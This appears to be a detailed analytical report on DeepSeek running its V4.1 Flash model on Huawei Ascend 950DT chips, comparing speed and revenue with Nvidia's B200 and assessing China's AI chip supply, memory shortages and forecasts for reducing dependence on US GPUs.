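The links between chips matter too, because a mixture-of-experts model is spread over many of them. In one of DeepSeek's test setups, 64 cards share V4.1 Flash's 384 experts, six to a card. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token has to travel to the cards that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Shan and colleagues calculate from DeepSeek's paper that a simple version of V4 Flash would spend nearly half its time in these layers on communication. Using eight cards would reduce the traffic, but each card would hold 48 experts and have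 to fetch far more parameters from its memory.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025), a presentation by the director of a Huawei laboratory, compares a system of 384 older Ascend chips with Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 GPUs. Huawei's system had 1.7 times the peak computing speed and twice the total link capacity, but needed more than five times as many chips.

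### What DeepSeek released for Ascend

DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Huawei's Ascend chips in mind, and the model ran on them from the day it was released. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek has served part of its API traffic on Ascend since then. On release day, V4 worked properly only with Nvidia's and Huawei's software, whereas V3 and R1 had worked only with Nvidia's when they were released.

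On 30 September, DeepSeek published Ascend support for six of its software components, named in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). The serving software DeepInfer followed on 20 October, and DeepInfer's production code for Ascend followed on 1 December.

| Software | What it does |
|---|---|
| TileLang | A language for writing kernels, with a compiler that turns them into code for the chip |
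| TileKernels | A library of kernels |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies tables of numbers, which is most of a model's arithmetic |
| FlashMLA | Calculates attention |
| DeepSelect | Picks the experts for each token |
| DeepEP | Carries tokens between the cards that hold the experts |
| DeepInfer | Schedules requests, manages memory and runs the other parts as one service |

Suppose an agent sends a long program file and asks for a bug fix. DeepInfer finds the part of the file whose results are already in the cache and sends only the rest to prefill. In each layer, FlashMLA relates the new tokens to earlier ones, DeepSelect picks experts for the new tokens, DeepEP sends the tokens to those experts, and DeepGEMM does the experts' arithmetic. DeepInfer then repeats the decode step until the reply is complete.

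All six September components match tools that DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia's chips, according to 21世纪经济报道. The newspaper says the December release joined separate parts into a working service. The release added asynchronous scheduling, in which the server's ordinary processor prepares the next step while the AI chip works on the current one. Another addition, reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), makes the model write in a fixed format that other programs can read, such as JSON.

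Nvidia's and Huawei's chips now share one codebase, and a developer can switch between them by changing a setting, according to 钛媒体's *华强北B300整机喊到2400万元前夜，DeepSeek摊开了国产推理算力的经济账*. The underlying kernels still differ, so DeepSeek has to tune a new model twice, once for each company's chips, but improvements to scheduling or caching can work on both.

Caixin points out that other Chinese companies can use the code to run DeepSeek's models on their own Ascend cards. Any that do could take a little of the load off DeepSeek. The public code is up to 5% slower overall than DeepSeek's own because it lacks a hand-tuned part of FlashMLA, according to *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a 钛媒体 contributor's analysis of the code and its charts.

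### The figures of 1 December

DeepSeek measured V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950DT machines between 4 and 6 p.m. on Tuesday 1 December. The average request had 98,440 input tokens, and 97.2% of the input came from the cache. Half of the requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and nine in ten within 459. The model then wrote 137.9 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, per second for each user.

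It could start so quickly because it had little new text to read. 凤凰网科技 gives the prefill speed as 26,030 new tokens per second per card at full load. At that rate, one card would need 3.8 seconds to read 98,440 tokens. With 97.2% of them cached, only about 2,760 are new, and reading those takes about a tenth of a second. If DeepSeek also counts the cached tokens, the reported speed rises to 929,600 tokens per second, but the card does the same amount of work.

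These are good results for people who use agents, but they are less informative about free chat, where someone may paste in a new document or return to a conversation whose cache is gone. The first token would then take seconds on either company's chips.

DeepSeek calculated that each Ascend card brought in 117.9 yuan (about $18) per hour, against 318.1 yuan (about $48) for the rival card. Both sums use off-peak prices and assume that the machines run at 80% of their capacity. The ratio is:

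117.9 / 318.1 = 0.37

The two hours fell in DeepSeek's peak period, when prices double. 大G看科技 therefore calls the Ascend figure conservative and puts it at 235.8 yuan at peak prices. Peak prices would also double the rival's revenue, so the ratio would stay at 37%. These revenue figures are theoretical, like the $38 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek gave in October.

DeepSeek did not name the rival. 21世纪经济报道 concluded that it was Nvidia's B200 or the GB200, which combines B200-class GPUs with an Nvidia processor. Its conclusion is very probably right, because DeepInfer supports only the Ascend 950 and the design that those GPUs use.

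### How large is the gap?

How far Ascend trails depends on the task and on how many people share a card.

| Measure, per card | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B200 or unnamed rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with eight-bit numbers (TFLOPS) | 804 | 4,500 | 18% |
| Attention in prefill (TFLOPS) | 425 | 1,350 | 31% |
| Attention in decode (TFLOPS) | 372 | 1,024 | 36% |
| Prefill in DeepSeek's service (new tokens per second) | 26,030 | about 78,000 | 33% |
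| Decode, 8 users per card (tokens per second) | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| Decode, 64 users per card (tokens per second) | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| Decode, 256 users per card (tokens per second) | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |
| Revenue (yuan per hour) | 117.9 | 318.1 | 37% |

*A TFLOPS is a trillion calculations per second. 钛媒体's contributor read the decode speeds off DeepSeek's charts, so they are approximate.*

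The attention speeds come from the notes to FlashMLA, and they agree well with the revenue figures. If Ascend is about a third as fast at attention, the central operation, it should earn about a third as much revenue unless the rest of the software wastes a lot of time, which DeepSeek's software for Ascend does not seem to do.

Attention probably can't get much faster on this chip. 21世纪经济报道 reports that after an update in late November, FlashMLA used 98.5% of the Ascend's available computing speed in prefill and 86.1% in decode. Both percentages imply a maximum of about 432 TFLOPS. Code that reached that maximum would make attention in prefill only 1.5% faster. Better software could still speed up other operations, but it is unlikely to close a threefold gap.

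In decode, Ascend reaches about 93% of the B200's performance when eight people share a card. 钛媒体's contributor attributes this to memory, since decode mostly waits for data and Ascend's memory is about half as fast as the B200's, a much smaller gap than in peak arithmetic. That can't be the whole explanation, because a chip limited only by memory would reach about 50%. With so few users, both chips probably spend much of their time on fixed delays, such as passing tokens between cards. With 256 users, the ratio falls below 50%, which suggests that arithmetic has started to matter as well.

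The 93% figure is therefore of little use to a company short of computing power, which wants to serve as many users on each card as it can. DeepSeek did not say how many users shared a card on 1 December. The contributor estimates about 64, based on the speed of 138 tokens per second.

Comparing the two chips with the same number of users still understates the B200's lead, because each B200 user gets faster replies. At 138 tokens per second per person, an Ascend card can serve about 60 people and a B200 about 185, based on interpolation between points on the charts. Ascend therefore serves 32% as many people at that speed.

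The speeds also offer a rough check on DeepSeek's revenue figures. In an hour at full load, an Ascend card that does only prefill earns:

- new input: 93.7 million tokens at 1 yuan per million = 93.7 yuan
- cached input: 3.25 billion tokens at 0.02 yuan per million = 65.1 yuan

That makes 158.8 yuan, or 127 at 80% load. A card that only decodes, serving 64 users, generates 30 million tokens an hour, worth 121 yuan, or 97 at 80% load. DeepSeek's average of 117.9 lies between the two figures for 80% load, as expected. The same calculation for the rival gives a range that includes 318.1.

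The numbers are consistent with one another, but they cover one model on one type of machine for two hours. The 80% load is an assumption, and DeepSeek divided its cards between prefill and decode differently on the two systems, which affects average revenue. Other Ascend machines may perform differently. Shan and Patel found many versions of the Ascend 950 with different core counts and amounts of memory, because Huawei also sells chips that fall short of the full specification.

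### When is a slower card worth buying?

Replacing one rival card takes 2.7 Ascend cards, so Ascend is cheaper for the same work if each card's full cost is below 37% of the rival's. The full cost includes the purchase price spread over the card's life, its share of the server and building, electricity and maintenance. If, for example, a rival card costs 100 yuan an hour in all, the Ascend cards that replace it save money at 30 yuan an hour each (81 yuan in total) but not at 40 yuan (108 yuan in total).

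DeepSeek published no costs, so its figures don't support its claim, repeated by 每日经济新闻, that Ascend is among the most economical in the world. In September, 电子技术应用ChinaAET's *单卡最高超25万，华为AI芯片大涨价！* (2026) reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, up 20% to 50% in two months because fast memory was scarce.

The price of Nvidia's chips depends on where the buyer is. On 2 December a dealer in Shenzhen told 钛媒体 that a server with eight B300 GPUs, a newer model than the B200, cost 24 million yuan in China. The same server sold for less than 5 million yuan abroad. That is 3 million yuan per GPU in China and less than 625,000 abroad. An Ascend card at 250,000 yuan costs about 8% of the Chinese price but more than 40% of the foreign one.

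The comparison is rough because the server price includes parts besides the GPUs, and the B300 is faster than the B200, which would lower the threshold below 37%. Even so, for the same work, Ascend looks much cheaper than a B300 bought in Shenzhen but no cheaper than one bought legally abroad. Much of its price advantage comes from the US export rules.

Rents support the same conclusion, though the source is poor. 中财网, summarising a broker's note, gives monthly rents of 90,000 yuan for a 950DT machine and 335,000 yuan for a B200 machine. If both machines have the same number of cards, a 950DT card rents for 27% as much as a B200 card, comfortably below the threshold. The summary does not give the number of cards, and it wrongly describes the 117.9 yuan of revenue as a cost.

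The threshold also depends on Nvidia's prices. According to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the price of renting a B200 without a long-term contract rose 28% between May and November. If Huawei's prices rise as fast, Ascend chips won't become more competitive on price.

Electricity costs hardly affect the result. Shan and colleagues put a B200's power use at about 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's. At half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, that costs 1.1 yuan an hour. If an Ascend card used as much, running 2.7 of them would cost about 3 yuan in electricity for every 318 yuan earned.

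The 37% threshold matters most to a company that can choose between the two. DeepSeek often can't, because it can't legally buy Blackwell chips for use in China. Where its only alternative is no card, an Ascend card is worth buying if it earns more than it costs. At 117.9 yuan an hour, a card would recover its quoted price of 250,000 yuan in about three months of continuous work. In practice it would take longer, because some users pay nothing and the card also needs a server and a network.

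### How soon could Ascend ease DeepSeek's shortage?

When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it warned that its capacity to serve the model would be limited until the second half of the year, when it expected Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems, the South China Morning Post reported. DeepSeek also expected to cut V4 Pro's price sharply once it had those systems in large numbers.

The 950DT was not due until the last quarter of 2026. By 1 December, some were handling what DeepSeek described as large-scale traffic, but it did not say how many cards it was using. It may have had few when it limited free users in mid-November. The Ascend chips that served V4 in April were probably older models or early samples.

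电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference. If each chip does 37% of the work of a rival card, 160,000 would match about 59,000 of those cards. That is nearly 30 times the roughly 2,000 GPUs that, by the estimate given earlier, processed 155 trillion tokens a day in October.

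If DeepSeek gets all these chips, the shortage that led to the November limits could end, unless demand grows just as fast. But deliveries might take more than a year because Huawei's production capacity is limited. Free users may therefore not benefit much from them until well into 2027 or later.

### Can DeepSeek train on Ascend?

In training, a model processes text, and software measures the errors in its predictions and adjusts its parameters to reduce them slightly. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Engineers need extra kernels for the adjustments, and thousands of chips have to combine their results before the next step can begin. If one card fails, the whole run may have to stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model, whereas during inference the server can send the request to another card.

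Small differences in rounding can also cause trouble. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order may give a slightly different total. According to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek wrote its own kernels for V4 to keep the order the same, because it wanted reinforcement learning to be stable. In this training, a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. If the chips that generate the answers round differently from the chips that adjust the model, the model learns from answers it would not have written in quite the same way. Moving to Ascend would require kernels that are just as exact.

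Reinforcement learning may still be the first part of DeepSeek's training to use Ascend chips. Generating the model's answers is inference, which Ascend chips already do well, so they could handle that step while Nvidia chips update the model. DeepSeek has not said that it divides the work this way.

In April the South China Morning Post reported that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. The December release did not change that, because DeepInfer only runs finished models. 钛媒体 notes that Nvidia's B300 servers, its software and years of experience with large clusters remain the standard for large-scale training.

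21世纪经济报道 cites several unidentified sources who say DeepSeek will train a new generation of models on Huawei's next generation of chips, and gives no date. The plan would make sense for DeepSeek, which cannot freely buy the best Nvidia chips. But when Liang talked to investors in May about training a model as large as the biggest American ones, he named Nvidia chips.

Shan and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's technology "in 2028 or even 2027". They argue that the companies need each other because DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove what its chips can do. They also point to pressure inside and outside DeepSeek for an entirely Chinese system, and they consider Huawei's software mature.

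The speeds DeepSeek reported six weeks later make the forecast plausible for inference. But the forecast does not separate training from inference, and DeepSeek could use mainly Huawei's technology while still using some of Nvidia's. For example, the forecast would already have come true if DeepSeek served its users on 160,000 Ascend cards and trained its models on 20,000 Nvidia GPUs.

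## How else can Chinese companies reduce their need for US GPUs?

By late 2026, besides buying from Huawei, Chinese companies were designing their own AI chips, buying from smaller Chinese chipmakers, and building models that run on many kinds of chip or need less computing. But most Chinese AI chips come from the same factories and need the same scarce memory, so a company that switches suppliers may only be taking chips that another Chinese company would have bought.

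### The 2027 budgets

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, four people familiar with the plans told Reuters. The new US rule on overseas rental had made that supply from Nvidia less certain. Reuters reported the shift on 2 December, and AsiaOne carried the report as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Other early-December accounts of the shift go back to the same report.

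Only Tencent's plans included figures. It had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. If it lost all access to Nvidia, most of the money would go to those suppliers. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent. None of the companies had settled on an amount because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

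With half of its 30 billion yuan, Tencent could buy 60,000 Ascend 950DT cards at the price Huawei was quoting in September, 250,000 yuan each, not counting the cost of servers. By DeepSeek's measurements, these would do the work of about 22,000 leading Nvidia cards. DeepSeek alone reportedly wants 160,000 950DTs.

ByteDance had started shifting its spending toward Chinese chips well before the rule. Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that by May the company was giving them a larger share of its budget, to reduce political risk and respond to Beijing's wishes.

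The companies do not seem to expect to replace everything they lose. Three of Reuters' sources thought AI investment by Chinese cloud providers would slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the US rule, "It sets everyone back in China."

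### Chips designed in-house

A company that runs the same few models billions of times a day can design a chip around them and leave out whatever those models don't need. It also avoids paying another chip designer's profit margin and is the chip's first customer.

Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, the unit that designs its Zhenwu chips. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, makes the P800. Baidu said in April 2025 that it had linked 30,000 P800s in one cluster. In *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, which covers both companies' chips alongside Huawei's, the market researcher TrendForce warns that the gap between China's demand for computing and its supply is widening.

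ByteDance has been developing chips since 2020. Bao's *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产* describes a chip team of more than 1,000 people, over 500 of whom work on AI chips. According to the reports Bao collects, ByteDance planned to make at least 100,000 of its own inference chips in 2026 and perhaps 350,000 later. The company has not published these figures, but two of Reuters' sources said it would spend more on its own AI chips in 2027.

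ByteDance is also designing a CPU, the general-purpose processor in a server, for mass production in the second half of 2027. This would reduce its dependence on Intel and AMD, but not on Nvidia, because a CPU does a GPU's work far more slowly. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, is helping ByteDance get production capacity at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

ByteDance has also kept looking for outside help with AI chips. TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026) reported advanced talks in October with MediaTek, another Taiwanese company. A month later, the head of ByteDance's AI chip team, Shi Yunfeng, submitted his resignation, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026). His departure may delay future designs but should have less effect on chips already in production.

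### Specialist chipmakers

Cambricon has long supplied ByteDance. Tom's Hardware reported that the company aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but that only about one in five of the chips SMIC made for it met the required standard. Cambricon's third-quarter sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, so it may well miss the target.

Other specialists depend heavily on a few large customers. Tencent may direct more of its 2027 spending to Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in. ByteDance reportedly planned to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company. In *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, Chen (2026) considered this one of the Chinese industry's most significant sales so far. Moore Threads, founded in 2020 by a former head of Nvidia's Chinese business, offers tools for adapting programs written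 for Nvidia's CUDA. Such tools can save customers some of the work of changing chips, but customers still have to tune their programs to make them fast.

Biren makes the boldest claim. A Biren public relations employee told Chu that the company's next flagship, the BR20X, was with leading customers for testing and delivered "H200-level performance out of the box". That would be a considerable achievement, because the H200's peak speed with eight-bit numbers is about two and a half times that of the Ascend 950DT.

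Biren's claim that the BR20X is "H200-level" is hard to judge without test results, because it could refer to arithmetic speed, memory speed, or speed on one AI model that suits the chip. Even if the BR20X matches the H200 on all three, the H200 is from the generation before Blackwell, and Biren would still have to find a factory to make its chip in large numbers.

### Models that are less demanding

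A model that runs on many kinds of chips lets its users buy whichever are available. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, said its SenseNova Loop-9B worked with chips from more than ten Chinese makers on the day it came out. By comparison, DeepSeek's V4 worked properly only with Nvidia's and Huawei's software on its release day.

SenseTime had an easier task than DeepSeek. The "9B" in the name presumably means nine billion parameters, which take up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single card. DeepSeek's V4 models are at least 30 times as large and have to run on several cards at once, so a chipmaker also has to provide fast links between them. The ten companies' support for a small model is therefore weak evidence that they could serve a large one.

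Companies can also design models that need less computing. DeepSeek does this with sparse attention, and its rivals have made similar savings. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The following month, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, introduced a design that cut the KV cache by up to three quarters.

Distillation reduces the computing needed for training by having a model learn from a stronger model's answers instead of learning everything from scratch. Zhu Wenjia, a senior executive in ByteDance's research team, called this the easiest way to get a very capable model within a few months, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*. ByteDance decided against it, partly because using another model's answers makes it harder to tell how well pre-training has worked.

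Efficient models need fewer chips for the same work, but the amount of work may grow, as it seems to have done at DeepSeek after it launched V4.1 Flash. American companies can also copy any technique that Chinese developers publish and use it on far more chips.

### SMIC's factories

Companies such as Cambricon design chips but pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC is China's only foundry able to produce 7-nanometre-class chips. "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC introduced its version in 2018 and has since moved on to much denser processes, which fit more circuits into the same area and use less power.

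Liang and Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that 15 Chinese chipmakers were competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity by July. They considered this competition a more immediate problem than chip design.

SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about the factories. It estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. Suppose each has room for 80 large AI chips, and that 20% of the chips work, as at Cambricon. Making 500,000 usable chips would then take:

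500,000 / (80 × 0.2) = 31,250 wafers a year

That is about 2,600 a month, or 4% of the estimated capacity. If the estimate is right, SMIC could make several million AI chips a year even with poor yields, although it also has to make processors for phones. A small chipmaker could still be short of capacity, because SMIC decides who gets it and Huawei is a much bigger customer.

Yield, the share of chips that work, matters as much as the number of wafers. If Cambricon's yield rose from 20% to 60%, it would get three times as many working chips from the same wafers, without SMIC having to install new machines.

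### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is probably the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. It delivers data much faster than ordinary memory, so the processor spends less time waiting while a model writes its reply.

The United States tightened controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. In October 2026, Chinese AI chipmakers still could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), which cites Reuters. Some bought it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. In September, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised the prices of their AI chips, as Huawei did, because memory was becoming more expensive.

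China's best hope of making its own HBM is CXMT, a memory company reported to have invested in DeepSeek. CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced version of HBM, by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could follow in 2027.

Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, against about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix of South Korea. CXMT has to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. In tests, the usable chips also performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. CXMT is willing to start production anyway, which suggests that its customers are desperate, since they will probably pay more than foreign memory would cost at normal prices.

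Huawei is harder to assess. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that Huawei was shipping chips with what it called its own HBM but had not named the manufacturer, and that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei may be using stockpiled foreign parts, an undisclosed supplier, or both, so outsiders can't tell how long it can keep up its present output.

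### Machines, foreign factories and electricity

China can't end these shortages just by building more chip factories, because US and allied export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that even some of the machines the company can buy were taking more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). A machine ordered that month might not arrive until the end of 2028. Zhao expected supplies for AI to stay tight through 2027 and memory supply to catch up with demand only in the middle or second half of 2028.

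Chinese companies now have less access to foreign chip factories. Reuters reported that TSMC had suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers after the November rule stopped certain firms from using its factories without individual licences. TSMC was steering them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are several generations older than 7-nanometre. This may affect ByteDance's plan to make its CPU there.

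Electricity is a smaller problem. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, but parts of China have plenty of cheap electricity. The 160,000 Ascend chips DeepSeek wants would need about 350 megawatts if each used 2.2 kilowatts, the figure given earlier for Nvidia's B200 with its share of the data centre. DeepSeek's planned campus in Inner Mongolia could supply nearly three times that.

Huawei's faster schedule for new chips does not remove the shortages either. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

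### How many chips, and how much demand?

Forecasts of Chinese chip output differ widely, partly because forecasters count different things. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The same plan allowed for up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip, across the whole Ascend range. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because each 910C contains two dies.

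The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, deliberately assumed a much higher number to show that Huawei would fall behind Nvidia even then. Digital Citizen's *China’s Domestic Chip Shipments Could Reach 5 Million Units in 2026* gives the highest figure, which covers all Chinese makers, and forecasts growth of about 30% a year.

| Maker and type of figure | 2026 | 2027 or later |
|---|---|---|
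| Huawei, reported plan for the 910C | 600,000 | – |
| Huawei, deliberately high assumption | 2 million | 4 million in 2027 |
| Cambricon, target | 500,000 | – |
| ByteDance's own inference chips, reported plan | at least 100,000 | perhaps 350,000, no date |
| All Chinese makers, highest estimate | 5 million | about 6.5 million in 2027 |

*Number of chips. The last figure for 2027 applies the expected growth of 30%.*

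Huawei's 2026 output is probably much closer to 600,000 AI chips than to 2 million, judging by its expected revenue. The company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That works out to a plausible $20,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, but only $6,000 for 2 million, about a sixth of what Huawei was asking for a 950DT.

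The revenue also gives a rough idea of demand. Forkast estimates that Huawei could take about 50% of the Chinese market, while The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* gives a higher figure. Those shares imply that Chinese customers are spending $20 billion to $24 billion a year. At that level of spending, the five million chips in the table's highest estimate would cost less than $5,000 each on average, so many of them must be small and cheap.

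Demand is higher than these sales. Tencent and Alibaba together had planned to spend roughly $9 billion or more on Nvidia hardware in 2027, which would bring the total to around $30 billion before counting ByteDance's budget. Chinese chipmakers might therefore be meeting at most two thirds of demand. The investment researcher Bernstein, cited by Forkast, expects them to meet 55% in 2027, up from 17% in 2023.

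### Running models and training them

Chinese companies are much closer to doing without US GPUs for inference than for training. DeepSeek serves some of its users on Ascend chips, and ByteDance is making its own inference chips and buying others from Iluvatar CoreX. MiniMax, another model developer, runs its latest model on Chinese chips. For inference, these companies mainly need more chips, since a slower chip can still serve users, but fewer of them.

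Chinese companies have made some progress in training models on Chinese chips. ByteDance completed the pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on them, Yicai Global reported on 7 December. Pre-training is the longest stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. ByteDance described the work as preparation for larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese processors, so it probably still trains its biggest models on Nvidia chips.

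The experience of two smaller companies, however, suggests that Chinese chips cannot yet take over the training of major models at short notice. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model by late November, after the US rule began to restrict the rental of computing overseas, including in Malaysian data centres. Moonshot warned that losing access to overseas computing could increase the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

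Chinese chips could sooner take over writing training text, which is inference, like generating the answers for reinforcement learning. ByteDance's researchers estimate that leading American laboratories pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, and that other models wrote at least half of them. Producing 100 trillion good tokens may mean generating 1,000 trillion and discarding most of them. An Ascend card running V4.1 Flash for 256 users at once writes about 9,900 tokens a second, so around 3,200 cards could generate 1,000 trillion tokens in a year.

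### When could China do without US GPUs?

Bernstein expects China's capacity to make AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028, one of the earliest dates forecast. CITIC Securities, one of DeepSeek's investors, expects Chinese chips to meet the training and inference needs of more large models in 2027. Morgan Stanley thinks Chinese suppliers will meet 86% of the country's demand by 2030.

Two commentators quoted by Chu in the state-run Global Times were optimistic because of DeepSeek's release of its Ascend software on 1 December. Huang Haifeng argued that Chinese models, Chinese chips and real users now support one another. Liu Dingding said replacing foreign chips had become fully viable, and that Nvidia must either ease its restrictions on sales to China or lower its prices. But Nvidia does not control those restrictions, since Washington and Beijing decide what it may sell there.

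Huawei seemed finished when the United States cut it off from American technology in 2019, but it developed replacements and recovered. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the American think tank CSIS, takes this as evidence that export controls will not stop Chinese innovation. Industry observers quoted by Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* consider the move to Chinese chips irreversible, even if Washington relaxes its rules. This is plausible because no Chinese company can be sure that the rules would stay relaxed.

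Sceptics doubt that China can make enough AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a problem by 2030, but thinks Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even 4 million Huawei chips in 2027 would provide only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's chips that year. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, also expects production to remain limited in the near future, because all Chinese AI chip companies depend on SMIC.

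These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Bernstein and Morgan Stanley compare Chinese supply with Chinese demand, while Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output. Chinese chips could have 86% of the home market and still provide only a few per cent of the world's AI computing power. Market share can also mislead, because Chinese chipmakers would have nearly all of the market if Nvidia sold nothing in China, even if they made no more chips than before.

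Bernstein's forecast for 2028 is hard to reconcile with the reports from the factories. Zhao does not expect enough memory until mid-2028 at the earliest, and CXMT still throws away most of the HBM3E it makes. For the forecast to come true, yields would have to improve quickly, or demand would have to fall because companies give up on what they can't get. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a longer-range projection that China will make 66% of its own advanced chips by 2035. That figure covers more than AI chips, but it suggests a much slower change.

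Of these commentators, only Lim starts from DeepSeek's November limits, arguing in a column that Chinese AI has a long way to go. The limits support the sceptics on one point, since they show that a leading Chinese company could not get enough computing power from Nvidia or Huawei in late 2026. They are much weaker evidence about 2028, because DeepSeek set them when few of its Ascend 950DT chips could have been running, and because American companies that can buy all the Nvidia chips they can afford also limit their free users.
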